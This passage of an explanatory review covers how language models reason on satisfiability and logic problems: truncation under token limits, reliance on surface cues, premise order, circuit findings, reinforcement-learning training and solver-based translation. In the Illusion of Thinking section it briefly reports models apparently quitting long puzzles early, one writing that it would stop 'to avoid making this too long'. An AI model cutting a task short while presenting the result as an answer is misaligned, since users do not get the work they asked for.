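A reasoning model could run out of tokens even when its search is correct, because harder problems generally require it to write more, as o1's growing output on grid puzzles suggested. If the limit measured on the hand-built backtracking network held for random 3-SAT with 100 variables, a search could take more than six times the 32,768 tokens that Es-sebbani and colleagues allowed most of their models.

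When the budget runs out, the text stops before the model answers. Es-sebbani and colleagues counted these cases as wrong but also reported how often they happened.

| Model | Output limit in tokens | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 16,384 | 30.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 16,384 | 14.9% |
| QwQ 32B | 32,768 | 3.6% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 32,768 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32,768 | 1.3% |
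| GPT-OSS-120B | 32,768 | 0.0% |

Truncation therefore does not explain GPT-OSS-120B's drop to 40% on the contradictions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, by contrast, gave no usable answer on nearly half of the contradictions across all sizes. It was right on 32.1% and wrongly answered "satisfiable" on 20.2%. Its 0% scores from 50 clauses upwards may be due as much to the budget as to its logic.

An experimenter can tell a truncated answer from a wrong one by checking whether the output stopped at the length limit or the model ended it. Rerunning the truncated cases with a higher limit then shows how many the model would have got right. The position of any mistake in the written steps also helps, because reaching the limit can't cause an error made long before it. A model may also stop well short of the limit with its search unfinished, as R1 did on a ten-variable formula. This looks like an ordinary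 wrong answer and isn't counted in a truncation rate.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether output limits explained the failures reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested reasoning models on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 12 take 4,095.

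As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Near the size where their accuracy dropped to almost zero, they started writing less, although most were far below their output limits (64,000 tokens for R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test treated a failure to write out a very long list of moves as an inability to solve the puzzle. By Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so the 13-disk solution wouldn't fit within the 64,000-token limit. In a revised comment, Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well below that limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one published output, a model stopped, writing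 "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They were usually right and needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by revising their paper, dropping the puzzles with more than 12 disks but pointing out that reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within roughly the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

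The evidence on hard output limits favours Shojaee and colleagues, because running out of room can't cause a wrong move at step 40. Lawsen's suggestion that models cut their work short is harder to rule out, since it would fit the drop in reasoning near the point of collapse, but it doesn't explain the early wrong moves. The program test shows that the models could write the method as a program, not that they could carry out hundreds of steps without an error. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same problem size.

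The Tower of Hanoi also differs from satisfiability in what makes the output long. Its solution is a very long list of moves, but a simple rule determines each one, so no search is needed. A witness for 50 variables is only 50 values long, and nearly all the writing goes into finding it. Asking for a more compact answer, as Lawsen did, would therefore save a model very little writing on a hard rule set.

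## Do today's models use surface cues when they judge rule sets?

When GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B misjudged a rule set, they usually called it satisfiable. A model with that habit scores well on any test where most rule sets are satisfiable, much as BERT could get many SimpleLogic problems right by counting rules. Zhang, Chen and Chen designed a test that gives no credit for such habits. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, o1 and several versions of Claude, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas and more than 700 2-SAT formulas. The models received bare clauses, so difficulty with English can't explain their errors.

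### How a constant answer earns a high score

The first experiment used 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Nearly all random formulas of this size are satisfiable at 3.5, and almost none are at 5.5. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" at every ratio, so their accuracy was close to 100% at the low end and close to zero from 5.0 upwards. Only GPT-5 and o1 did much better at those higher ratios. o1 tended to answer "unsatisfiable" and made more mistakes than the others at 3.5.

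Many studies report a score called F1 alongside accuracy. It combines precision, the share of the model's "satisfiable" answers that are right, with recall, the share of satisfiable formulas that the model recognises:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "satisfiable" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of satisfiable formulas in the test.

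| Share of satisfiable formulas | Accuracy of a constant "satisfiable" | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.10 |

The constant answer looks excellent on the first test set and respectable on the second, although the model hasn't used the formula at all.

The models that answered "satisfiable" throughout didn't even use the number of clauses as a cue, though it would have given them the right verdict on most formulas at both ends of the range. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as the ratio of clauses to variables rose, but its share of such answers fell later and more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas. This pattern could come from a search that sometimes fails or from a loose association between many clauses and the answer "unsatisfiable".

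The number of guesses the models reported did not peak near the critical ratio, unlike a conventional solver's. The models seem to have invented these figures to fit the requested format, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers.

Zhang, Chen and Chen then made the clause count misleading by using only unsatisfiable formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable, a range where most random formulas are satisfiable. They used 70 formulas at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables, though most models stopped before the largest. The share recognized as unsatisfiable dropped sharply from 25 variables onwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the rest at first but also declined, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku missed almost all of the larger formulas.

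### Pairs that differ by one edit

For the main test, the researchers gave each unsatisfiable formula a satisfiable twin. They tried reversing a single literal, then replacing a literal with another variable, then deleting a clause, stopping once a solver confirmed that the edited formula was satisfiable. In the unsatisfiable food example, changing the fact "grapes" to "no grapes" would make the formula satisfiable.

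The score is the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs in which the model judges both formulas correctly. The table compares ADR with accuracy for three imaginary models on ten pairs.

| Behaviour | Satisfiable formulas right | Unsatisfiable formulas right | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "satisfiable" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each formula | 5 of 10 on average | 5 of 10 on average | 50% | 0.25 on average |
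| Finds every witness but only some contradictions | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 0.6 |

The ADR can never exceed the accuracy on either kind of formula, so a model that does well on only one kind still gets a low ADR.

The two formulas in a pair have the same variables and almost the same number of clauses. If a model's answer depends only on features like these, and it answers "satisfiable" with probability p, it gets both formulas right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. If the ADR is well above 0.25, the model's answers must depend on the edit.

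A low rate is weaker evidence because it has several possible explanations. The model may rely on cues, use a correct search method but often make mistakes, or answer "satisfiable" whenever it fails to find a contradiction. Zhang, Chen and Chen treat low rates as a sign of shallow heuristics, which is only one of these possibilities.

### Results for 3-SAT and 2-SAT

With 5 to 10 variables, the better models judged nearly all the 3-SAT pairs correctly. At 25 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.79, or about 55 of 70 pairs, while models without reasoning training were typically below 0.2, no better than random guessing. o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than these models but also got worse as the problems grew. From 25 variables on, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%.

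GPT-5's ADR dropped to 0.35 at 50 variables, but that figure is unreliable because only about 20% of the runs finished before a time limit. It presumably covers only the finished runs, perhaps five correct pairs out of fourteen, since the rate couldn't have been above about 0.20 if unfinished runs had counted as wrong. The main finding at this size is that GPT-5 usually didn't answer in time.

The 2-SAT test used 70 pairs at each size up to 50 variables. GPT-5 had a high ADR at every size it attempted, from 10 to 50 variables. DeepSeek's reasoning model did well at small sizes but was unstable at 25 variables. Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than 10 variables because it kept answering "satisfiable". In their introduction, the researchers mention very high rates beyond 50 variables for GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's model, but the largest 2-SAT formulas they describe have 50.

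Models with a higher ADR also gave valid witnesses more often. This supports the researchers' interpretation of a high ADR, because a model is very unlikely to produce a valid assignment for a hard formula from a general impression of it.

The researchers also converted the 3-SAT pairs into other problems with the same answers. One was vertex cover, where the model must decide whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every line. Across all models, the verdict stayed the same in 75.3% of cases. This doesn't by itself show that the models use a stable method, because a model that always said yes would also give the same verdict every time. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 on the formulas to about 0.27 on the networks. The conversion changes the wording and also makes the problem larger, so either change could have caused the drop.

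The strongest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025, so the rates don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### When the rules are out of order

Reordering the rules never changes what follows from them, but it changes how easy the proof is to find. If the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, a model can read down the list and apply each in turn. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much models depend on this order. It used SimpleLogic-style problems with invented adjectives, in which the conclusion always followed. The model had to write out a proof, and its answer was marked wrong if the proof contained even one invented fact or rule.

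The table gives the percentage of correct proofs for problems that need 12 rules and contain no irrelevant ones. The "mixed" order has no overall relation to the order of the proof.

| Model | Proof order | Mixed order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

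When the order of the rules misled the models, they tended to apply the next rule on the list even though one of its conditions had no support, and then made up the missing fact. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in proof order and in 30.0% when they were reversed. Adding irrelevant rules increased the effect of order.

Models can depend even more on surface cues when they don't write out their reasoning. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports on transformers trained to do multi-step arithmetic internally. Models trained on steps that were always in order learned to work through them one by one. Those trained on shuffled steps relied on a shortcut and got only about 40% of five-step problems right.

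These models are old or small, and there is little evidence on current ones. In 2026, 2-SAT tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues showed that clause order still affected the accuracy of open reasoning models. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the order of the premises kept most of the tested models from committing some fallacies that people also commit, so the usual order isn't always best.

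Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, seem to report the opposite, but they compared one random sentence order with another. Their problems describe people standing in a line, with sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of four GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Two random orders should give about the same average score, so the result doesn't show whether a model would do better with the sentences in the order of the line. The problems also don't need a chain of inferences, because anyone who is in front of somebody and is known to stand at an end must be at the front.

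### True, false and invented facts

A model may also use world knowledge instead of the given rules. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a test called PrOntoQA to detect this. One problem includes the statements that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are not herbivorous. The model must judge whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. Other versions use false statements, such as "All mammals are cats", or invented words, such as "wumpus". Each rule has one condition, and the proofs take one, three or five steps.

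GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT were tested with eight worked examples in each prompt. A program translated each sentence of the models' written reasoning into logic and checked whether it followed from earlier ones. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance. It did best with true statements, and on these it did no worse on five-step proofs than on three-step ones, apparently because it could skip steps using facts from its training. With invented words, its accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance when the problem's sentences were in the reverse order of the proof.

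Yet 93.2% of the model's individual steps in the five-step problems with invented words were strictly valid. It mainly had trouble choosing among valid steps. From "Fae is a carnivore", for example, it might conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is true but doesn't help to show that she is not herbivorous. Such detours were the most common first mistake in failed proofs, and the longer one lasted, the less likely the model was to return to the correct proof. Accuracy on final answers alone would not have shown whether the model had trouble applying rules or choosing which to apply.

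By 2025, the leading models had almost solved the short versions of this test. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested models from three different years on 300 problems with false statements, irrelevant sentences and proofs of one to three steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent. API errors and resource limits left some runs incomplete, and o3 answered only 123 problems in the second condition.

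| Model | Year | Question alone | With forward chaining explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93.3 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| o3 | 2025 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 98.7 | 100 |

The researchers also checked the reasoning behind the correct answers. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning contained every step of the proof in at least 99% of these answers. GPT-4, when given no further instructions, had mostly written only "True" or "False". False statements no longer stop a good reasoning model from applying rules over three steps.

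Models can still struggle to choose the right step in larger problems. Huang and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Rameshkumar and others in which leading reasoning models failed abruptly once they had to look a modest number of steps ahead, even though they had not used up their token budgets. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) also cites work from that year by Balappanawar and colleagues, which showed that the believability of statements affects how models apply several rules of propositional logic. A shared task at the SemEval-2026 workshop, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), tested for this effect with 960 short arguments, in which valid and invalid arguments were equally often believable. Systems lost points if their accuracy depended on believability.

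### The same rules in different words

Jiang and Zhai also tested definite rules built from invented words. Each problem appeared in two versions with the rules in the same order, one worded "If a and b, then c" and the other "c holds whenever a and b hold". When the conclusion didn't follow, the program had broken its proof at a single point but kept a rule for the conclusion, so models couldn't find the answer just by checking whether such a rule was present. The models had to answer without written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems for which they got both versions right.

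| Model | 4 rules | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5 | 69.0 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 55.0 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 79.5 | 58.5 | 46.5 | 37.0 | 27.0 |

Both versions of a problem have the same answer, so guessing produces a different score here than on the matched pairs. Tossing a coin for each version gets both right 25% of the time, while always giving the same answer gets both right 50% of the time. Once problems reached 32 rules, all eight models in this experiment scored within four points of chance on the first version.

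Each model got one phrasing right and the other wrong in 18% to 32% of cases. These differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy on the two phrasings differed by less than two points for every model. Some of the differences may be ordinary randomness rather than an effect of wording, since the researchers didn't measure how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt twice.

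Wording had a clearer effect in the problems about people in a line. Beyond the effect of reshuffling, replacing sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" lowered GPT-4.1's score by 9.1 points and GPT-5's, again at minimal effort, by 11.2 points. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions although half the right answers were "no". With invented direction words, agreement between the two versions was hardly better than chance for every model tested, even when the prompt explained how the words were related.

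Written reasoning removed most of these errors. For lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 averaged 77.1% on the original wording with no reasoning and 99.9% at high effort. On the reworded problems, it averaged 99.4% at high effort. With 2,048 people, however, it scored 94.0% at high effort on the original wording and 65.0% when about half the sentences were reversed. None of these answers hit the output limit. Wording therefore still affected accuracy at high effort, but mainly on much larger problems.

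### Inside Mistral and Gemma

Scores show what a model gets right, while circuit studies try to find out how. A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for one in three open models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, with problems like this:

- A or B implies C.
- D implies E.
- A is true. B is false. D is true.
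- What is the truth value of C?

Each problem has five variables, two rules and three facts, and answering it requires applying one rule. After seeing a few worked examples, the models wrote a short proof that began with the fact that decides the answer, such as "A is true". Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B got about 70% and 83% of the proofs right on problems that used only "or". Gemma-2-27B got 86% right on a mixture of "and" and "or".

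Hong and colleagues studied the moment just before the model writes the first letter of its proof, because it must already have found the right rule and fact by then. In Gemma-2-9B, they identified four groups of attention heads, the units within each layer that carry out attention:

1. Some heads find the rule that ends in the variable in question. One of them puts over 85% of its attention on the right place.
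2. Others carry the information about that rule to the position where the answer begins.
3. A third group concentrates on the relevant facts.
4. The last group picks out the variable that the proof should start with.

Attention to the right words doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, so the researchers ran the model on the original question and on one that asked about E instead of C. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If this pushed the answer from "A" towards "D", the head had a causal role.

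They also tested whether the circuit was enough by itself, by letting 13 heads work normally and fixing all the others to their values from the altered question. The right letter still scored higher than the wrong one, by 94% of the normal margin. When they took any of the four groups out of the circuit, most or all of that margin disappeared, and in three cases the wrong letter scored higher.

Another test swapped the positions of the two rules, which doesn't change the correct answer. Giving the model the position information from the swapped version misdirected the rule-finding heads and shifted its answer. These heads evidently look up where the relevant rule is, which a model would need to do to apply the rules but not to count them. The other two models had similar groups of heads, and the largest also had heads that responded to the difference between "and" and "or".

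This is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can contain a working procedure for applying a rule, learned without special training on the task. But the finding is very narrow, since the circuit handles one inference and Hong and colleagues haven't tested whether the same heads take part in longer chains. The problems also don't require guessing or backtracking. Small three-layer transformers that they trained on the task reached nearly perfect accuracy with a less orderly mechanism, so a model can perform well without neatly organized components.

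A model can also contain both a circuit that follows rules and components that don't. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues, who found content-independent mechanisms for judging short arguments, but these were entangled with knowledge of the world. A model could apply a rule correctly and still give a wrong answer because the conclusion conflicts with that knowledge.

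### For and against real rule-following

The best evidence that models follow the rules is GPT-5's performance on matched pairs of 2-SAT and 3-SAT formulas. Clause counts and similar cues are useless in both kinds of pair, so a model that depended on them should do badly on both. GPT-5 did well on 2-SAT with 50 variables but had trouble with 3-SAT at that size. A model that follows implications would show this difference, because 2-SAT never requires a guess inside another guess. The 3-SAT formulas also have more clauses, so their length may contribute to the difficulty, but such cues can't explain the success on 2-SAT. R1's written searches on small formulas also suggest rule-following, but they are weaker evidence.

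The evidence that models use surface cues is strongest for those that answer immediately. They change their answers when the wording changes, and they do no better than guessing on problems with several dozen definite rules, although forward chaining would solve every one. They also tend to answer "satisfiable", so it is hard to credit them for being right about satisfiable rule sets. The main objection to the view that reasoning models apply a general method is that they stop succeeding beyond some problem size, though such a method would work at any size.

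The weight of that objection depends on what counts as following a rule. Jiang and Zhai require correct answers across the whole family of problems, at every size and in every equivalent wording, and every model they tested fails. They take their idea of competence from Noam Chomsky, who distinguished knowing a language from using it. By that distinction, however, someone who makes a mistake multiplying twenty-digit numbers can still know long multiplication. Making more errors as the number of steps grows is therefore compatible with knowing the rule. It is harder to reconcile that knowledge with errors that appear when only the wording changes, and GPT-5.4 still made many of these on problems with 2,048 people.

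## What lets a model handle larger rule sets?

Researchers have found two ways to get correct answers on larger rule sets. One is to train the model further on logic problems, which raises the size at which it starts to fail. The other is to have the model translate the rules into clauses and pass them to a SAT solver, which does the search. The solver's answer can still be wrong if the model mistranslates the rules.

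### Rewarding correct answers

Choosing hard training problems helped fine-tuned classifiers, and training on written backtracking searches helped small transformers, but both methods need a correct label or a worked solution for every example. Reinforcement learning only needs a way to check answers. On logic problems, it usually works like this:

1. A program generates a problem.
2. The model writes several answers to it, each with its own reasoning.
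3. A checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. When the model succeeds often enough, the program makes the problems harder.

Satisfiability suits this method because formulas are easy to generate and assignments are easy to check.

The last step matters because the model learns from differences between its own answers. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If the problems are equally hard, a model that solves 54% of them will almost always produce both right and wrong answers, while one that solves 2.3% will fail all eight times on about 83% of problems.

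### Training on formulas with five variables

In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The models received bare clauses and had to give a satisfying assignment. A correct assignment earned 1, a wrong one 0, and an answer in the wrong format −1.

The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 40 new formulas at a time. If it solved fewer than 75%, it trained on another 250 formulas of the same size. Otherwise, the program added two clauses. The final model had trained on 500 formulas with 13 clauses and 500 with 15, all with five variables. The table shows the percentage of formulas it solved in a single attempt.

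| Variables | Clauses | Literals per clause | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 3 | 53.9 | 89.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 39.3 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 19.2 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 12.3 | 44.7 |
| 7 | 20 | 3 | 21.5 | 64.6 |
| 7 | 40 | 3 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 40 | 4 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 40 | 4 | 4.5 | 10.3 |

The first two rows are the training sizes, and the others are larger. The model improved at every size, so it learned something that carries over to larger formulas. But it still failed on about nine in ten of the 40-clause formulas in the table, which have at most 256 possible assignments. A conventional solver handled all 1,000 of the harder test formulas in 0.14 seconds.

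The number of clauses seems to matter more than the number of variables. With 20 clauses, going from five variables to seven made almost no difference to accuracy. Doubling the clauses to 40 cut accuracy from 64.6% to 8.6%, but it also made solutions rarer, from about 11 of the 128 assignments to about two. This scarcity can't explain most of the drop, because formulas with four literals per clause, seven variables and 40 clauses also have about 11 solutions on average, and the model solved only 9.2% of them. Most of the drop probably comes from having more clauses to read and check, although longer clauses also force fewer values and so leave more to guess.

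Every formula in the study was satisfiable, because the program picked an assignment first and then used only clauses that were true under that assignment. The models therefore got no practice in recognising contradictions, which many models already miss. This training could even strengthen a tendency to answer "satisfiable", and testing only on satisfiable formulas can't show whether it did.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics, science and programming questions. The smaller model's average score rose from 43.4 to 48.2 and the larger one's from 61.7 to 63.4. The order of training mattered, since the larger model's average fell from 61.7 to 53.5 when it trained only on formulas with 15 clauses. Another round of training on harder formulas lowered the smaller model's average to 46.9 but raised the larger one's to 64.8. Liu and colleagues describe this as a plateau, though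 only the smaller model's scores clearly show one.

### Deeper proofs and richer rules

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more training models need as problems get harder. Their problem generator, ScaleLogic, controls the depth of the proof and the kinds of rule it uses independently.

Each problem lists facts, rules and four candidate conclusions, and the model must pick the conclusion that follows. A program builds a proof for each candidate by working backwards from the conclusion. It adds a rule that would prove the conclusion, then rules that would prove that rule's conditions, and so on down to the chosen depth. Each new condition uses a new made-up word, so every conclusion has only one proof. The program then breaks three of the four proofs by deleting a fact or rule or, where the logic includes "not", by reversing one literal.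 It also adds up to five irrelevant rules. Each wrong candidate has the same kind of proof as the right one, but with one flaw somewhere in it, so surface cues are hard for the model to rely on.

Each of the five levels of logic adds one kind of rule to those before it. A rule with "or" in its conclusion doesn't establish which option is true. If Alice is a pet, and pets are cats or dogs, it doesn't follow that she is a cat. The program either adds a fact that rules out "dog" or adds a rule so that both options lead to the same conclusion.

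The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for each level and maximum depth. The only reward was for picking the right candidate. They counted the training steps until the model got 90% of new problems right. At every level, the number of steps T fitted a power law in the depth D:

T = a × D^γ

Here a is a constant, and γ is the exponent that sets how quickly the training required grows with depth, so doubling the depth multiplies the training by 2^γ. The last column of the table gives the best average score on eight mathematics and science tests among models trained at that level. The untrained model scored 49.4.

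| Rules allowed | Example of the added kind | γ | Cost of doubling the depth | Best average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 52.0 |
| With "and" | If Alice is a vertebrate and has fur, then Alice is a mammal | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 52.0 |
| With "not" | If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is not a bird | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 53.9 |
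| With "or" | If Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 4.3 times | 56.2 |
| With "anyone" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 60.1 |

A power law fitted the results better than an exponential, which grows much faster. At the highest level, the model needed 98 training steps for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long chains of reasoning aren't a fundamental limit of the transformer and that better training could overcome them. However, each curve was fitted to only a handful of depths, mostly with one training run per depth, so the power law may not hold for much deeper proofs.

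The number of training steps needed depended much more on the logic than on the length of the text. Single-condition problems of depth 96 had about 3,000 tokens and took 80 steps, while problems of depth 8 at the highest level had 744 tokens and took 98. The researchers also padded the single-condition rules with empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False". This made the rules look like those of the higher levels, but the exponent stayed at about 1.

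Training was more efficient when the difficulty rose gradually. On problems with "and", the exponent was 1.33 when training increased the depth each time the model reached 70% accuracy, 1.70 when it mixed all depths from the start, and 2.36 when it used only the deepest problems.

A program that knows the rules can solve each ScaleLogic problem in time proportional to the size of the proof, without the kind of search that makes 3-SAT hard. The proofs never assume something and derive a contradiction from it. The power law therefore describes how much training a model needs to learn longer and more complicated chains, but it doesn't show how the training needed would grow for random 3-SAT in the critical region.

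### Beyond the training depth

Wang and colleagues then tested models from the highest level on proofs deeper than any they had trained on, allowing up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. Models trained on deeper proofs stayed accurate at greater depths, but all of them eventually failed. The two trained to depths 12 and 14 fell to random guessing at about three times their training depth. At depth 28, the trained 4-billion-parameter model got 40% right, where guessing would give 25%. Of six much stronger general models that hadn't trained on ScaleLogic, only Qwen3.5-397B did as well at that depth.

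Both studies therefore tested models on problems larger than those in training. Both found limited gains, but neither produced a model that keeps its accuracy as problems grow. SATURN's tests also used at most eight variables, while T5 failed on rule sets with 50.

### Which training helps with other tasks

Wang and colleagues compared their problems with SATURN's by training the same model on both. They made the 3-SAT formulas larger while keeping three clauses per variable. The last column again shows the average on the eight tests of mathematics and science.

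| Training problems | Steps to 90% accuracy | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.39 |
| 3-SAT, 5 variables, 15 clauses | 19 | 50.53 |
| 3-SAT, 8 variables, 24 clauses | 52 | 52.81 |
| 3-SAT, 10 variables, 30 clauses | 66 | 54.15 |
| 3-SAT, 12 variables, 36 clauses | 105 | 54.10 |
| ScaleLogic, depth 8 | 98 | 55.72 |
| ScaleLogic, depth 14 | 414 | 60.05 |

The benefit of SAT training levels off at 10 variables, while ScaleLogic's keeps growing. But ScaleLogic's depth-14 model trained for about four times as many steps as the largest SAT model. When training is about the same length (105 and 98 steps), the difference is only 1.6 points. The evidence for levelling off also comes from only two sizes, and the SAT formulas had three clauses per variable, well below the critical ratio. Harder formulas or longer training might have helped more.

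For satisfiability itself, the most useful result is in the middle column, where a small model learned to solve 90% of 12-variable formulas in 105 training steps. Problems of that size therefore don't require a huge amount of training, at least outside the critical region.

The gains on other tests depended on rewarding correct answers. When the researchers rewarded answers at random, or only for being in the right format, the average score on those tests didn't improve. After training on correct written proofs instead, the model got 97.3% of new ScaleLogic problems right, but its average on the other tests fell from 49.4 to 24.1.

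A model rewarded only for its final choice could learn to guess well without a valid proof. To check for this, the researchers used a theorem prover to examine 1,768 correct solutions from a model trained to depth 8. In these solutions, 94.6% of the statements in the model's reasoning followed from the problem's facts and rules. The final answer followed from statements the model had already made in 89.4% of the solutions. The model seems to have learned mostly sound inference, although this training included no worked proofs.

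### Giving the search to a solver

Three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC, helped to establish a different approach, in which a language model translates a problem into a formal language and a conventional program solves it. The food rules show how this works. Suppose there is no steak and there are grapes, and the question is whether "no carrots" follows. The model numbers the variables, with carrots as 1, steak as 2, apples as 3 and grapes as 4, and writes each sentence as a clause with a minus sign for "not":

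| Sentence | Clause |
|---|---|
| If carrot and not steak then apples | −1, 2, 3 |
| If apples and grapes then no carrots | −3, −4, −1 |
| If no carrots and no steak then no apples | 1, 2, −3 |
| No steak | −2 |
| Grapes | 4 |
| Carrots (the negation of the conclusion) | 1 |

The solver finds the set unsatisfiable, so "no carrots" follows. Finding this answer by hand took a guess and a contradiction, but with the solver the model only has to get six translations right.

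Hazra and colleagues tried this on their menu puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo translated the diners' preferences into clauses, and the solver MiniSAT solved them. Accuracy was close to 100% at every ratio of clauses to variables, including in the critical region, and much higher than GPT-4's without the solver. But the puzzles follow a fixed template, and Hazra and colleagues point out that a simple conventional program could translate them too.

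Grid puzzles are less uniform because they contain several kinds of clue. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o wrote Python or Prolog programs to solve ZebraLogic puzzles and scored above 97.5% on the smallest ones. On most of the hard puzzles, even the older and smaller CodeLlama-13B did better by writing code than the models that reasoned step by step in words. Some failures occurred because the model misread a clue and wrote a program for the wrong puzzle.

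### How translation goes wrong

A small mistake in translation can change the answer without an error message. If the model drops the "no" from the second food rule, the clause becomes "−3, −4, 1". Carrots, apples and grapes without steak then satisfy all six clauses. The solver correctly reports that the clauses are satisfiable, so the system wrongly concludes that "no carrots" doesn't follow.

Leaving out the second rule has the same effect. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes this kind of error in optimisation problems with 4 to 10 written constraints. If a model translates only seven of nine constraints, the solver finds an optimal solution for those seven, and nothing in its output shows that two are missing.

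Removing a rule never makes a satisfiable set unsatisfiable, so if the solver finds a contradiction when a rule has been omitted, the full set is contradictory too. An omitted rule can only make the answer "satisfiable" wrong, and someone can test that answer by checking the solver's assignment against the original English rules. In the example, an assignment with carrots, apples and grapes would break the missing rule. A mistranslated rule is worse because it can also create a contradiction that isn't in the original.

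*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether translation remains reliable as problems grow. The study used 100 problems of each of four kinds: scheduling meetings in a calendar, planning trips, arranging meetings across a city, and grid puzzles. Six models either solved each problem directly or wrote a program to solve it, in ordinary Python or for the solver Z3. Solving directly worked better in 12 of 16 combinations of model and problem type for the four reasoning models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and in 4 of 8 for the other two models.

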